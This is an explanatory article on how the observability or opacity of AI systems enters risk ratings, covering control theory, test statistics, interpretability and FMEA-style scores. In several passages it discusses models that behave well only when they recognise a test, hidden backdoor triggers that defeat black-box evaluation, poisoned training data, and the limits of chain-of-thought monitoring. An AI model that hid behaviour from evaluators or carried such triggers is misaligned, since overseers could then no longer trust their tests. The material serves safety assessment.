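# Observability of AI systems in risk assessment: why systems that cannot be inspected are rated as riskier

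## What observability means and what makes an AI system opaque

Observability is the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and why, from what they can record, read or measure. Opacity is the lack of observability. Both matter in risk assessment because assessors need evidence about a system to judge how likely it is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. A common view holds that systems that provide very little evidence belong in the highest risk category. Whether assessors treat them that way, and whether they should, depends partly on what "cannot be inspected" means, because the phrase covers several different situations.

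### The definition from control theory

Observability is a term from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes. Rudolf Kalman asked in his 1960 paper *On the General Theory of Control Systems* how much an engineer can learn about a machine from its outputs, the quantities that instruments measure directly. For a car, his examples were speed, which a speedometer measures, and position, which a person can see. A machine's state is the smallest set of numbers one must know now to predict what it will do next. A system is completely observable if measuring its outputs over some finite time is enough to determine the exact value of every state variable. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, defines an observable system more simply as one in which nothing about the state stays permanently hidden from an outsider.

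Take a car coasting along a straight road with no force acting on it. Its state has two numbers, position *p* and velocity *v*. Position changes at the rate *v*, and velocity does not change:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix}p\\v\end{pmatrix}=A\begin{pmatrix}p\\v\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

A row *C* describes the instrument. It is (1 0) if the instrument measures position and (0 1) if it measures velocity. The reading equals *C* times the state, and the rate at which the reading changes equals *CA* times the state. Stacking the two rows gives the observability matrix. The car is observable exactly when the rank of that matrix, meaning its number of independent rows, equals the number of state variables, which is two. Yadav, in *Output feedback control, Observability and observer design*, sets out both cases:

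$$O_{\text{position}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\ (\text{rank }2),\qquad O_{\text{velocity}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\ (\text{rank }1)$$

An observer who tracks a car's position can work out its velocity, but one who sees only the speedometer can't work out where the car is. Two cars travelling at a steady 20 metres per second, one of which started 500 metres ahead of the other, produce identical speedometer records, so neither a longer record nor a more precise speedometer would tell them apart.

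Even the right instrument can miss information if it takes readings at the wrong times. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare course notes, an observer measures the position of an oscillating particle at regular intervals. If the interval is a whole multiple of half the oscillation period, the readings contain no information about the particle's velocity.

Gilbert (1963) concluded that an unobservable system has ways of behaving that no measurement of the available outputs can reveal. In the same year Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that a record of inputs and outputs identifies only the part of a system that the inputs can influence and the outputs can reveal. He noted that for some systems whose laws change over time, a stable system and an unstable one can both fit the same record, so the record may not show whether the system is stable.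 This is a problem for anyone who wants to certify a machine by testing it from outside. However, the result covers linear systems, and Kalman wrote that nothing was known about nonlinear ones. Neural networks are nonlinear, so his theorems are a reason for caution but prove nothing about them.

### Logs, metrics and traces

Software engineers borrowed the term "observability" from control theory, but they treat it as a matter of degree, whereas control theorists classify a system as either observable or not. Engineers want to find out why a service is failing without having to anticipate the fault, so they use logs, metrics and traces that the software produces as it runs. A log is a dated record of an event, such as a failed login. A metric is a number sampled over time, such as requests per second. A trace records the path of one request through every component that handles it. For an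 AI system, a trace records the model calls, the calls to outside tools and the results from one run, in time order.

These records can look normal while an AI system does harm. A loan-scoring service may respond within a fraction of a second and never crash, yet score applicants wrongly. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026) makes a similar point about language models, which can produce fluent but false text. It sorts the signals worth collecting into five layers, which from top to bottom are the model's internal activity, its reported confidence, its visible reasoning and actions, the service's operating metrics, and the timing of the processors. Reading the internal activity requires access to the model itself, whereas a separate program can monitor the reasoning and actions from outside. Sisodia found no system that connects signals across the layers, but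 the survey covered only five papers, so the evidence for this conclusion is weak.

### Neighbouring terms in one loan decision

People often use other terms to mean observability, and an example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a bank uses an outside vendor's neural network to score loan applications, and refuses an applicant because her score is below the cut-off.

If a bank has kept a loan applicant's data, the model version, the score and the cut-off, it can reconstruct what happened, and to that extent the system is observable. Interpretability covers methods for understanding how the network's internal computation turned her data into that score. An engineer who finds a group of units that respond to her postcode has made some progress. Explainability is the ability to give her reasons she can understand for this particular output, for instance that her debts are too high for her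 income. Such a reason may be clear but have little to do with the computation.

Transparency is what the bank and the vendor disclose to outsiders, including the fact that a model produced the score. A bank may keep excellent logs without publishing anything, and a vendor may publish everything about a network that nobody can follow. The logs may also be weak evidence if the applicant sues. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) points out that engineers collect logs and traces to keep a service running, while evidence has to survive a challenge in court or before a regulator, which requires proof that nobody has altered it.

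Monitorability, a newer term, is how well a reader of a model's chain of thought or actions can predict or detect some property of its behaviour. A chain of thought is the text a model writes as it works through a problem before answering. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) takes its definition of monitorability from Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, in which the experimenter chooses the property. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring network with a language model that writes a chain of thought about each application before recommending a decision. An experimenter could test whether a reader can tell if the model considered the postcode, or if the recommendation breaks the bank's lending policy. The experimenter could also change the postcode, see the recommendation flip, and test whether a reader could have told from the text that the postcode was responsible.

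A text can be monitorable without being a full or honest account. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. The loan model's text might omit half of what led to a recommendation and still let a reviewer catch every case in which the postcode changed the recommendation.

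### Where opacity comes from

Opacity has several causes, with different remedies. In *How the machine thinks*, a study of systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, Burrell (2016) distinguished three: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and the nature and scale of machine-learning algorithms themselves. In the loan case, the vendor may refuse to show the bank its network, but a contract or court order could require it to. If the bank's compliance officer has all the documentation but can't understand it, the bank needs a statistician. Missing records also cause opacity, because if nobody stored the model version that scored the applicant, disclosure and expertise can't recover it.

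Scale is harder to deal with. A traditional scorecard adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments. It may have ten named weights, and a loan officer can read the lending policy from them. A small neural network for the same job might take 30 facts about the applicant, pass them through two layers of 200 units each, and produce one score. Every unit multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds the results, and passes the total on only if it is positive. The network has 30 × 200 + 200 × 200 + 200 = 46,200 weights.

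Anyone who has those weights can recompute the refused applicant's score exactly, and can do the same for any other application. But no designer gave any of the weights a meaning. The training procedure adjusted them all together until the scores fitted the record of past loans. Each weight's contribution also depends on which other units are active, and that varies from applicant to applicant. The weights therefore don't show what general rule the network follows, if it follows one, or for which applicants it goes wrong. The bank can't test every possible application either, because 30 facts with ten possible values each make 10³⁰ combinations. Large language models have billions of such weights.

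*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when someone competent to understand it still fails to, for example because it has too many connections, or because the developer retrains it every few weeks and each version is obsolete before anyone finishes reviewing it. It is opaque in principle when no human, including its developers, is in a position to understand it. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all systems that learn from large datasets are opaque in both senses. Their claim about opacity in principle seems too strong. One of their grounds is that the underlying mathematics may not yet be known, but that is a limit of present knowledge, and Sisodia's survey already includes probes that recover simple statements, such as a person's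 occupation, from a language model's internal activity.

Kalman's rank test, control theory's test for observability, does not detect this difficulty. In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) applied the test to language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They define the state as the window of recent tokens that the model takes as its input. A reader who sees all the text has the entire state, so a standard language model counts as observable. This no longer holds when the provider places hidden instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of the user's text, because different internal histories can then lie behind the same words. Even without a hidden prompt, someone with the full text and all the weights could recompute every internal number and still not know why the model wrote what it did. Observability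 for AI systems has to include that explanation, which Kalman's test does not cover.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

How much an assessor can see depends on access, and the usual names for levels of access are not defined consistently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines the levels by how much of a model an outside tester can access before its release, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun define them by what an investigator can obtain after an incident. The two schemes differ most at the middle levels.

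| Access | Charnock and colleagues | Dehghantanha and Homayoun | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries and outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought | Inputs, outputs and behaviour visible from outside | A regulator submits test applications and reads the scores |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as certain activations or the probabilities behind an output | Logs, prompts, tool-call traces and configuration, without weights or training data | The bank reads its own records of the vendor's model |
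| White-box | Full internals, with freedom to train the model further | Weights, training data and the process that produced them | The vendor examines its own network |

A reader told that a model has passed a "grey-box evaluation" therefore still needs to know what the testers could see. In the broad sense, grey-box means seeing some of a system's records or design, so the testers may have had only output probabilities or only logs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the three levels as cumulative and moves logs, source code and training data into a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. That scheme seems better for rating risk, because a vendor with access to every weight may still not know what the bank's staff did with the scores.

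Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine an AI assistant at a financial advice firm that begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can compare its logs, prompts and stored documents with the bad advice, and might find a tampered document, but it cannot look inside the model. The model's provider can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs and has to reason from a substitute model, with much lower confidence in the result. Because the same assistant can be more opaque to one investigator than to another, a rating that calls a system opaque is incomplete unless it specifies the investigator.

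### Risk, and two readings of the claim

A hazard is a possible source of harm, in this case a network that refuses loans to people who would have repaid them. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Inherent risk is the risk before anyone applies safeguards, and residual risk is what remains afterwards. Suppose the network wrongly refuses 200 applicants a year, and reviewers recheck the refusals and correct 150 of these errors. The inherent risk is then 200 wrongful refusals a year, and the residual risk is 50. How many errors the reviewers catch depends on detectability, which is how easily someone can notice a fault before or while it does harm. An assessor may then place the system in a risk tier, a category that determines which requirements it must meet.

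The claim that opaque systems carry the highest risk can be read in two ways. On the harm reading, opacity makes harm more likely or worse. Reviewers who cannot see what a score was based on miss more of the bad scores, so the 50 might become 120. Wood and Rebera give a more serious example, in which an opaque recognition system flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a human checks the video, the mistake ends there. If the system is part of a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, there may be nobody able to stop it, and its users could not have restricted its use beforehand because they did not know which mistakes to expect. Wood and Rebera acknowledge that much of the danger comes from the weapon's autonomy, so the example is better evidence that opacity aggravates other risks than that it is dangerous alone.

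On the uncertainty reading, the opaque system may be no more dangerous than a readable one, but nobody can show that. The bank does not know whether its network wrongly refuses 20 people a year or 2,000, so an assessor who has to enter a figure enters 2,000. Wood and Rebera's argument also supports this reading, since they say opacity makes it harder, and perhaps impossible, to rule out particular behaviours. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar concern, that testers with too little access may miss a dangerous capability. Choosing the higher figure is a rule for acting without evidence, and another assessor could defend a different rule.

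The uncertainty and harm readings imply different ratings when an inspection finds nothing wrong. On the uncertainty reading, the rating should fall even though the model hasn't changed, because evidence has replaced a worst-case guess. One clean inspection changes much less on the harm reading, because later faults will be as hard to notice as before. The bank still has to keep the system visible to people who can overturn its decisions.

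## Why a system that cannot be inspected is judged riskier

Assessors give three main reasons for rating a system as riskier when it cannot be inspected. Its faults may go unnoticed for longer. Tests alone leave a wide range of possible failure rates. And doubt about a closed system should count against whoever chose to keep it closed. Each reason holds under different conditions, and critics have objected to all of them.

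### Late detection

According to the argument from late detection, the same fault does more harm in an opaque system because people take longer to notice it, and harm accumulates in the meantime. A fault that causes 100 harmful outputs a day causes 100 in total if the operator finds it after one day, and 9,000 if the operator finds it after ninety. Engineers account for this in some risk scores through detection ratings.

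The argument does not hold when early detection would not limit the harm, or when people can spot the fault from the results alone. If a model leaks a bank's entire customer file, the damage happens at once, so finding the leak the same day prevents little of it. People don't need to understand a weather model to see that it forecast sun on a wet day. Loan decisions are harder to check because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the bank's records won't show that the refusal was a mistake.

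The people affected by a system's mistakes can seldom find them either. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) point out that when a system tailors decisions to each person, people have few comparable cases, so unfair treatment is hard to detect, prove or contest. The same decision rules also apply to everyone, so a small bias reaches a large part of the population. If developers then retrain the system on its own past decisions, the bias can reinforce itself. Orwat and colleagues argue that such harm is hard to recognise afterwards, and they see this as a main justification for rules that apply beforehand.

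*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) notes that developers can test outcomes for bias, so incomprehensibility depends partly on how much effort a company makes. It gives the example of Amazon, which found by testing that its CV-screening system disadvantaged women. An assessor needs to estimate how long a fault would continue, and opacity is only one of the things that lengthen that time.

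### What a clean test record shows

Testers who can't look inside a system can only run it and count the failures. According to the argument from uncertainty, this count leaves a wide range of possible failure rates, and a careful assessor should rate the system by the high end of that range. An opaque system therefore gets a worse rating than one where inspection has narrowed the range.

The width of the range is easy to calculate when testers see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

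$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a system's failure rate were above 0.1%, 3,000 tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. So 3,000 clean tests show only that the rate is probably below 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 failures a day in a system that answers a million questions daily. The bound is about three divided by the number of clean tests, so a bound of one in a million requires about three million of them. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had no complications.

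*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the formula to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that passes them all has a harm rate below about 0.57%, with 95% confidence. If its true rate were 0.1%, it would still pass all 520 about 59% of the time.

Kaur nevertheless rejects the view that such tests are close to worthless. If a model might do harm either 1% or 0.5% of the time, a run on AdvBench with no harmful responses multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies them by only 1.3. The argument from uncertainty is therefore weak for common failures, which a few hundred tests will usually expose, and strong for rare ones.

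Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. *Design for Validation* describes a common requirement that the flight-critical parts of an airliner have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. By the 3/*n* formula, demonstrating this by testing would take three billion missions without a failure, or more than three million years of running one machine continuously. The paper concludes that engineers must analyze the design as well as test it.

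### Tests that differ from use

The formula assumes that the tests are independent. But AI testers often write prompts as variations on shared templates, and a model that passes one variation tends to pass the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 tests then count as about 880, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%.

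A mismatch between tests and real use is a bigger problem, because a system that passes every test on one mix of inputs could still fail at any rate on a different mix. Kaur compared two red-teaming benchmarks with 9,089 questions that real users had asked chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. Those users were mostly making ordinary requests, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

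Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that its makers test mostly in dry weather and then sell to someone in a snowy region. He also proves how far off a black-box estimate can be. Imagine a model that does harm whenever some trigger is present and otherwise answers exactly as a safe model would. The trigger appears in a share *ε* of test inputs and a share *δ* of real ones, *L* is the extra harm it causes on a scale from 0 to 1, and testers run *m* random tests. Whatever method they use to estimate the harm rate in real use, there is a model for which their expected error is at least

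$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

If the trigger appears in one test input in 100,000 but in half of real inputs, and always causes harm, then 3,000 tests leave an error of at least 12 percentage points. The guaranteed minimum error is much smaller when testers choose each question based on earlier answers. But Srivastava shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no feasible amount of testing will find a trigger that works like a password only the deployer knows. These worst-case proofs establish that such models are possible, but not how many exist.

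A model that can recognise a test could behave well during tests and badly elsewhere, and Kaur and Srivastava both cite evidence that models can detect evaluations. Suppose an assessor starts out 80% confident that a model is safe. She gives a 10% chance that it fails openly once in every 100 uses, and a 10% chance that it behaves well only when it recognises a test. After 520 clean tests, the chance that it fails openly has dropped below 0.1%. The chance that it behaves well only when it recognises a test has risen to 11%, and more tests of the same kind would not lower that figure, because such a model would pass them all.

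### What inspection adds

An assessor who reads a traditional loan scorecard and finds no points for postcode knows that no applicant will lose points directly for their postcode, however unusual the application, though another item might still act as a proxy for it. No number of test applications could rule out a direct penalty. Analysing a design shows how the system works, so it also provides evidence about cases that nobody thought to test.

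Inspection of a neural network is much less conclusive. The value of a clean inspection depends on how often the method finds real problems and how often it raises false alarms. Kaur calculates this for a red-team campaign. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, finding nothing once divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Matching that with a fixed list of prompts would take about 4,400 clean answers if the suspected harm rate were 0.1%. If the campaign succeeds against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, finding nothing divides the odds by only 1.5.

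Kaur leaves inspection methods for later work, but the same reasoning should apply to them once someone has measured both rates, which requires a reference model with a known problem. Laboratories often build such models for their red-team tests, but almost none report how often the tests succeed against them.

Srivastava's proof appears to make a stronger case for looking inside, but the advantage it shows comes partly from better data. Its formula gives a number of samples that is enough to estimate the harm rate in use with an internal probe, about 62,000 for a fairly good probe and a margin of five percentage points. The proof also lets white-box testers draw samples from real use, which its black-box testers can't do. With that access, and the ability to tell whether each output is harmful, testers would need only about 740 samples and no probe. Inspection matters most where people can't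 recognise a harmful output or can't sample real use before release.

### Who should pay for the doubt

The vendor of a closed system can usually supply evidence about it more easily than anyone else, and may profit from withholding it. If someone has to bear the consequences of the remaining doubt, it seems fair that it should be the party able to remove that doubt. By this argument, an assessor should count uncertainty against the vendor until the vendor opens the system.

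Cofone and Strandburg develop the idea using the principal-agent problem from economics, which arises when someone who is supposed to act for others, the agent, pursues private interests that the others can't observe. They treat companies and public bodies that make decisions by algorithm as agents of the public, to varying degrees. These agents often defend secrecy by saying that disclosure would expose trade secrets or help people game the system. Both claims may be true, but they may also conceal a design that serves the company at the public's expense, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

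Cofone and Strandburg therefore propose first disclosing the system's error rates, broken down by type of error and by social group. These figures reveal neither trade secrets nor ways to cheat. A lender's network might approve almost no bad loans while refusing a large share of people who would have repaid. That pattern suggests its designers protected the lender and let applicants bear the errors. Strong imbalances of this kind would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the company could rebut by justifying the imbalances. Some product-liability laws contain comparable presumptions. However, a lender can't count its wrongful refusals unless it lends to some people it would normally turn away.

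The argument is unpersuasive when nobody can understand how the system works. If a vendor has already published everything about an incomprehensible network, a worse rating won't produce an explanation. Cofone and Strandburg reply that developers can still describe the training data and main design choices of even the most inscrutable algorithm. That seems right, and it suggests penalising vendors only for withholding what they could disclose.

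A rating raised on this ground is mainly an incentive for vendors to disclose, and people who use it should know that. The argument does not imply that the closed system is dangerous, though a vendor's silence may be weak evidence of danger, since vendors with good figures and little to lose would tend to publish them.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is certain why lithium steadies mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex London used such cases to argue against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. Because medical theories are often wrong, he said, careful testing of what works should count for more than an explanation of why it works. *Data over dialogue* (2025) quotes his warning that preferring less accurate models "carries risks to patient health and welfare".

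One reply is that doctors may not have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, cite recent work in which interpretable models match the best accuracy and expose hidden flaws in black boxes. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known case for such models.

In a much-discussed example of a hidden flaw, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than average. Patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital records, because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. A test on similar records would have confirmed the prediction, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. London argued that the prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and that hospitals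 should use a model only for the exact task on which it has been validated. This is good advice, but someone first has to notice that the tasks differ, which is easier with a readable model.

Other critics question whether accuracy is enough. Mattioli and Pelillo report Christian Herzog's view that trust also requires justification and accountability. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* (2024) that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that designers have reason to consider this preference. Grote argues more narrowly in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem to the extent that it threatens a model's performance in new settings or the decisions doctors make with its help.

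The comparison with drugs is limited because, unlike a pill, an AI system can change after its trial and may recognise that it is being tested. Kaur recalls that early drug regulators took the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety, and that failures such as thalidomide led to the modern requirement for trials large enough to detect harm. London's argument is a good reason to lower the risk rating of an opaque system that has done well in large trials under real conditions, but not when the failures that matter are too rare to test for or the developer replaces the model every few weeks.

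### Opaque human decision-makers

Loan officers can't fully explain their decisions either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Much human judgement rests on hunches, and the reasons people give afterwards are often rationalisations. The psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues similarly suggest that people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide (reported in Young, 2022).

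In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that humans are opaque but denies that this settles whether AI should be held to a higher standard. Human thought processes evolved slowly and vary little, so people know roughly what to expect from one another even when they can't explain a particular choice. AI systems change quickly, and developers build them from different data for different goals. An algorithm may discriminate in ways that no human would and that nobody thinks to look for. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a higher standard for algorithms, but only in certain kinds of situations.

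Hill's reply depends on how well people know a given system. He concedes that if there were only one kind of opaque AI, and long observation had shown it to be as predictable as humans, the difference might disappear. The dispute is therefore partly about track records, which an assessor can examine case by case. Scale is a separate reason for caution, because a biased network affects every applicant, while a prejudiced loan officer affects only those who reach his desk. But a bank can submit the same application to a network a thousand times with only the postcode changed, which it can't do with a loan officer. Zerilli and colleagues compare the two, and they are right that the human alternative needs a rating too.

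### Interpretability as a means to something else

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, objects that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to another end, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. Treating the lack of interpretability as the problem means overlooking other solutions. A regulator worried about discrimination in lending can compare refusal rates between groups without understanding the model's weights, and Cofone and Strandburg's error figures work the same way.

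The objection holds when people can name the harm in advance and measure it in the outputs. It is weaker for faults that nobody has imagined and for models that behave differently when they detect a test. In those cases, information about the model's internal workings may be the only evidence.

Explanations can also be useful without accurately describing how a model works internally. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. But Mattioli and Pelillo warn that a plausible explanation that misrepresents the model can create misplaced confidence, especially in medicine. An assessor should therefore not lower a system's risk rating merely because it gives reasons for its outputs.

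### The costs of assuming the worst

Suppose an opaque tool for reading scans misses 60 of every 1,000 cancers and an explainable one misses 90. If a hospital rejects the opaque tool because nobody can explain it, and uses the explainable one instead, it misses 30 more cancers per 1,000.

Worst-case figures can also distort comparisons. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the 3/*n* rule because its pessimism compounds when people combine several estimates, and because people may compare its results with figures reached by another method. For example, if system A has no failures in 300 tests and system B has 24 in 3,000, an assessor who compares the rule's upper bound of 1% for A with the observed rate of 0.8% for B will rank A as worse. Yet a system with a failure rate of 0.8% would pass all 300 tests only about 9% of the time, so the evidence favours A.

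If nearly all systems trained on large datasets are opaque, as Wood and Rebera hold, then a rule that puts every opaque system in the top tier would put spam filters in the same tier as weapons, and regulators could no longer use that tier to decide which systems to examine first.

### Unknown risk and high risk

The bank's unmeasured network might wrongly refuse from 20 to 2,000 people a year. Suppose measurement shows that a second network wrongly refuses between 1,900 and 2,100. The second network is high-risk and needs repair, but the risk of the first is unknown, so the bank should start by finding out more about it. An assessor who records both as "high" hides that difference.

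Official definitions of risk differ, which adds to the confusion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two international standards. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which makes uncertainty part of risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, so an unexamined system may turn out to be safe. A rating that gives both a best estimate and a range works under either definition.

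Sometimes an assessor should still treat unknown risk as high. Kaur derives a rule from the costs of the two possible mistakes. A regulator should allow release only if the probability that the model is unsafe, multiplied by the cost of releasing an unsafe model, is no greater than the probability that it is acceptable, multiplied by the cost of a needless delay. If an unsafe release would cost 100 times as much as a delay, the odds that the model is unsafe must fall to 1 in 100. For a regulator who starts with even odds, the rule gives the number of clean, independent tests required:

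| Cost of an unsafe release compared with a needless delay | Suspected harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| 10 times | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 times | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Assessors can reasonably assume the worst about a system they cannot inspect when a missed danger would do far more harm than a delay, the harm would be irreversible, and the system has had far fewer tests than required. They gain little by assuming the worst about a music recommender, because its mistakes do about as much harm as a delay would.

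Precaution can also mean demanding the missing evidence. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) gives corporate opacity as one reason it can't put precise figures on AI's environmental harm. It recommends that developers complete standard risk assessments before releasing a model, including a test that weighs social benefits against environmental harm, and that independent checks replace companies' own reports. The approach suits cases like this one, where the companies already hold much of the data.

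## How risk scores count observability

Risk scoring methods differ in how much weight they give to opacity. Some multiply the other risk factors by a rating for how hard a fault is to detect. Others add a few points for opacity in a long questionnaire, and some leave it out. The choice of method determines whether an opaque system can reach the highest risk score, and what other problems it must have to get there.

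### Failure mode and effects analysis

The best-known score that includes detection belongs to failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method that American military engineers introduced in the late 1940s and car makers later adapted. A team lists the ways in which each part of a product could fail. It then gives every failure three ratings from 1 to 10: how severe the effects would be, how often the failure is likely to occur, and how likely the existing tests and inspections are to miss it. A fault that the checks will almost certainly catch gets a detection rating of 1, and a fault that nobody has any means of detecting gets a 10. The team multiplies the ratings to get the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000:

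$$\text{risk priority number}=\text{severity}\times\text{occurrence}\times\text{detection}$$

Suppose a team rates the wrongful refusals of a bank's loan network at 6 for severity and 5 for occurrence. If the bank lends to a small random sample of the people the network would refuse, it learns how many of them repay. The team might then rate detection at 2, which gives a score of 60. Without the sample, the bank cannot recognise a wrongful refusal, so the team rates detection at 10 and the same network scores 300.

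Detection has as much weight as severity in this method, since either can multiply the score by ten. Opacity may also raise the occurrence rating. In the car industry's rating tables, the top occurrence rating covers new technology with no history of use, so a team that doesn't know how often an opaque new system fails can enter a 10 there too. A high occurrence rating for lack of history fits the uncertainty reading of the claim about opaque systems, and a good test record should lower it. A high detection rating fits the harm reading, because faults that go unnoticed do extra harm, and it should stay high until somebody finds a way to notice them.

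### The objection to multiplying ranks

Critics have long objected that the three ratings are ranks, and that the product of ranks has no clear meaning. A failure with a severity of 8 need not be twice as bad as one with a 4. The products can therefore put failures in the wrong order. A possibly fatal fault with ratings of 10, 2 and 4 scores 80, while a minor nuisance with ratings of 4, 5 and 5 scores 100. The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings also produce only 120 different scores, so many dissimilar failures get the same score. Teams use the score mainly to decide what to fix first, so they need the order to be right even if the measurements are inexact.

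The problem with multiplying ranks is clear in detection, because the harm that gets through depends on the share of faults that the checks miss. When opacity raises the loan network's uncorrected refusals from 50 to 120 out of 200, that share rises from 25% to 60%. A team with such figures can multiply real quantities instead of ranks. Ranks can also hide large improvements. If reviewers go from catching 90% of errors to 99%, they miss a tenth as many, but their detection rating might only fall from 3 to 2, which cuts the score by a third.

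### Action priority tables

In 2019 the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaces the multiplication with a lookup table. The team still chooses three ratings, and each combination corresponds to a high, medium or low priority for action. When the priority is high, the team has to improve the product or its checks, or write down why the present ones are good enough. Severity counts most, then occurrence, then detection. These are the priorities for the most severe failures, with a severity of 9 or 10:

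| Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Opacity changes the priority most for severe failures that are rare but possible, with an occurrence rating of 2 or 3. These get a low priority if the checks will probably catch them and a high priority if the checks will probably miss them. This seems right, because rare failures are the hardest to rule out with a clean test record. Common severe failures get a high priority however visible they are.

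In the bottom row, a severe fault that nobody can detect still gets a low priority if its occurrence rating is 1. A team should give that rating only when the design makes the failure impossible, and an assessor who can't work out what general rule a neural network follows can seldom show that the design does so.

### NVIDIA's formula

The chip maker NVIDIA, which also releases AI models, has adapted the three-factor score to AI and named the third factor "observability". Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, set out the method, which has applied since August 2025. Engineers list the hazards of a product and score each one:

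$$\text{risk}=\text{likelihood}\times\text{severity}\times\text{observability}$$

$$\text{risk}=\text{frequency}\times(\text{duration}+\text{speed of onset})\times(\text{detectability}+\text{predictability})$$

| Factor | Component | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Frequency | High probability 4, medium 3, low 2, very low 1 |
| Severity | Duration | Permanent 2, intermittent 1, transient 0.5 |
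| Severity | Speed of onset | Instantaneous 2, rapid 1, gradual or cumulative 0.5 |
| Observability | Detectability | Latent fault 2, hard to detect 1, easily detectable 0.5 |
| Observability | Predictability | Random 2, uniform 1, localized 0.5 |

The names can mislead, because a high observability value means the hazard is hard to observe. Each of the three factors ranges from 1 to 4, so the lowest score is 1 × (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1 and the highest is 4 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 64.

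Poor observability can therefore make up for a very low probability. Take two hazards that both have the maximum severity, meaning that the harm is instantaneous and permanent. One is very unlikely, but latent and random. The other is highly probable, but easy to detect and localized. They get the same score:

$$1\times(2+2)\times(2+2)=16\qquad\qquad 4\times(2+2)\times(0.5+0.5)=16$$

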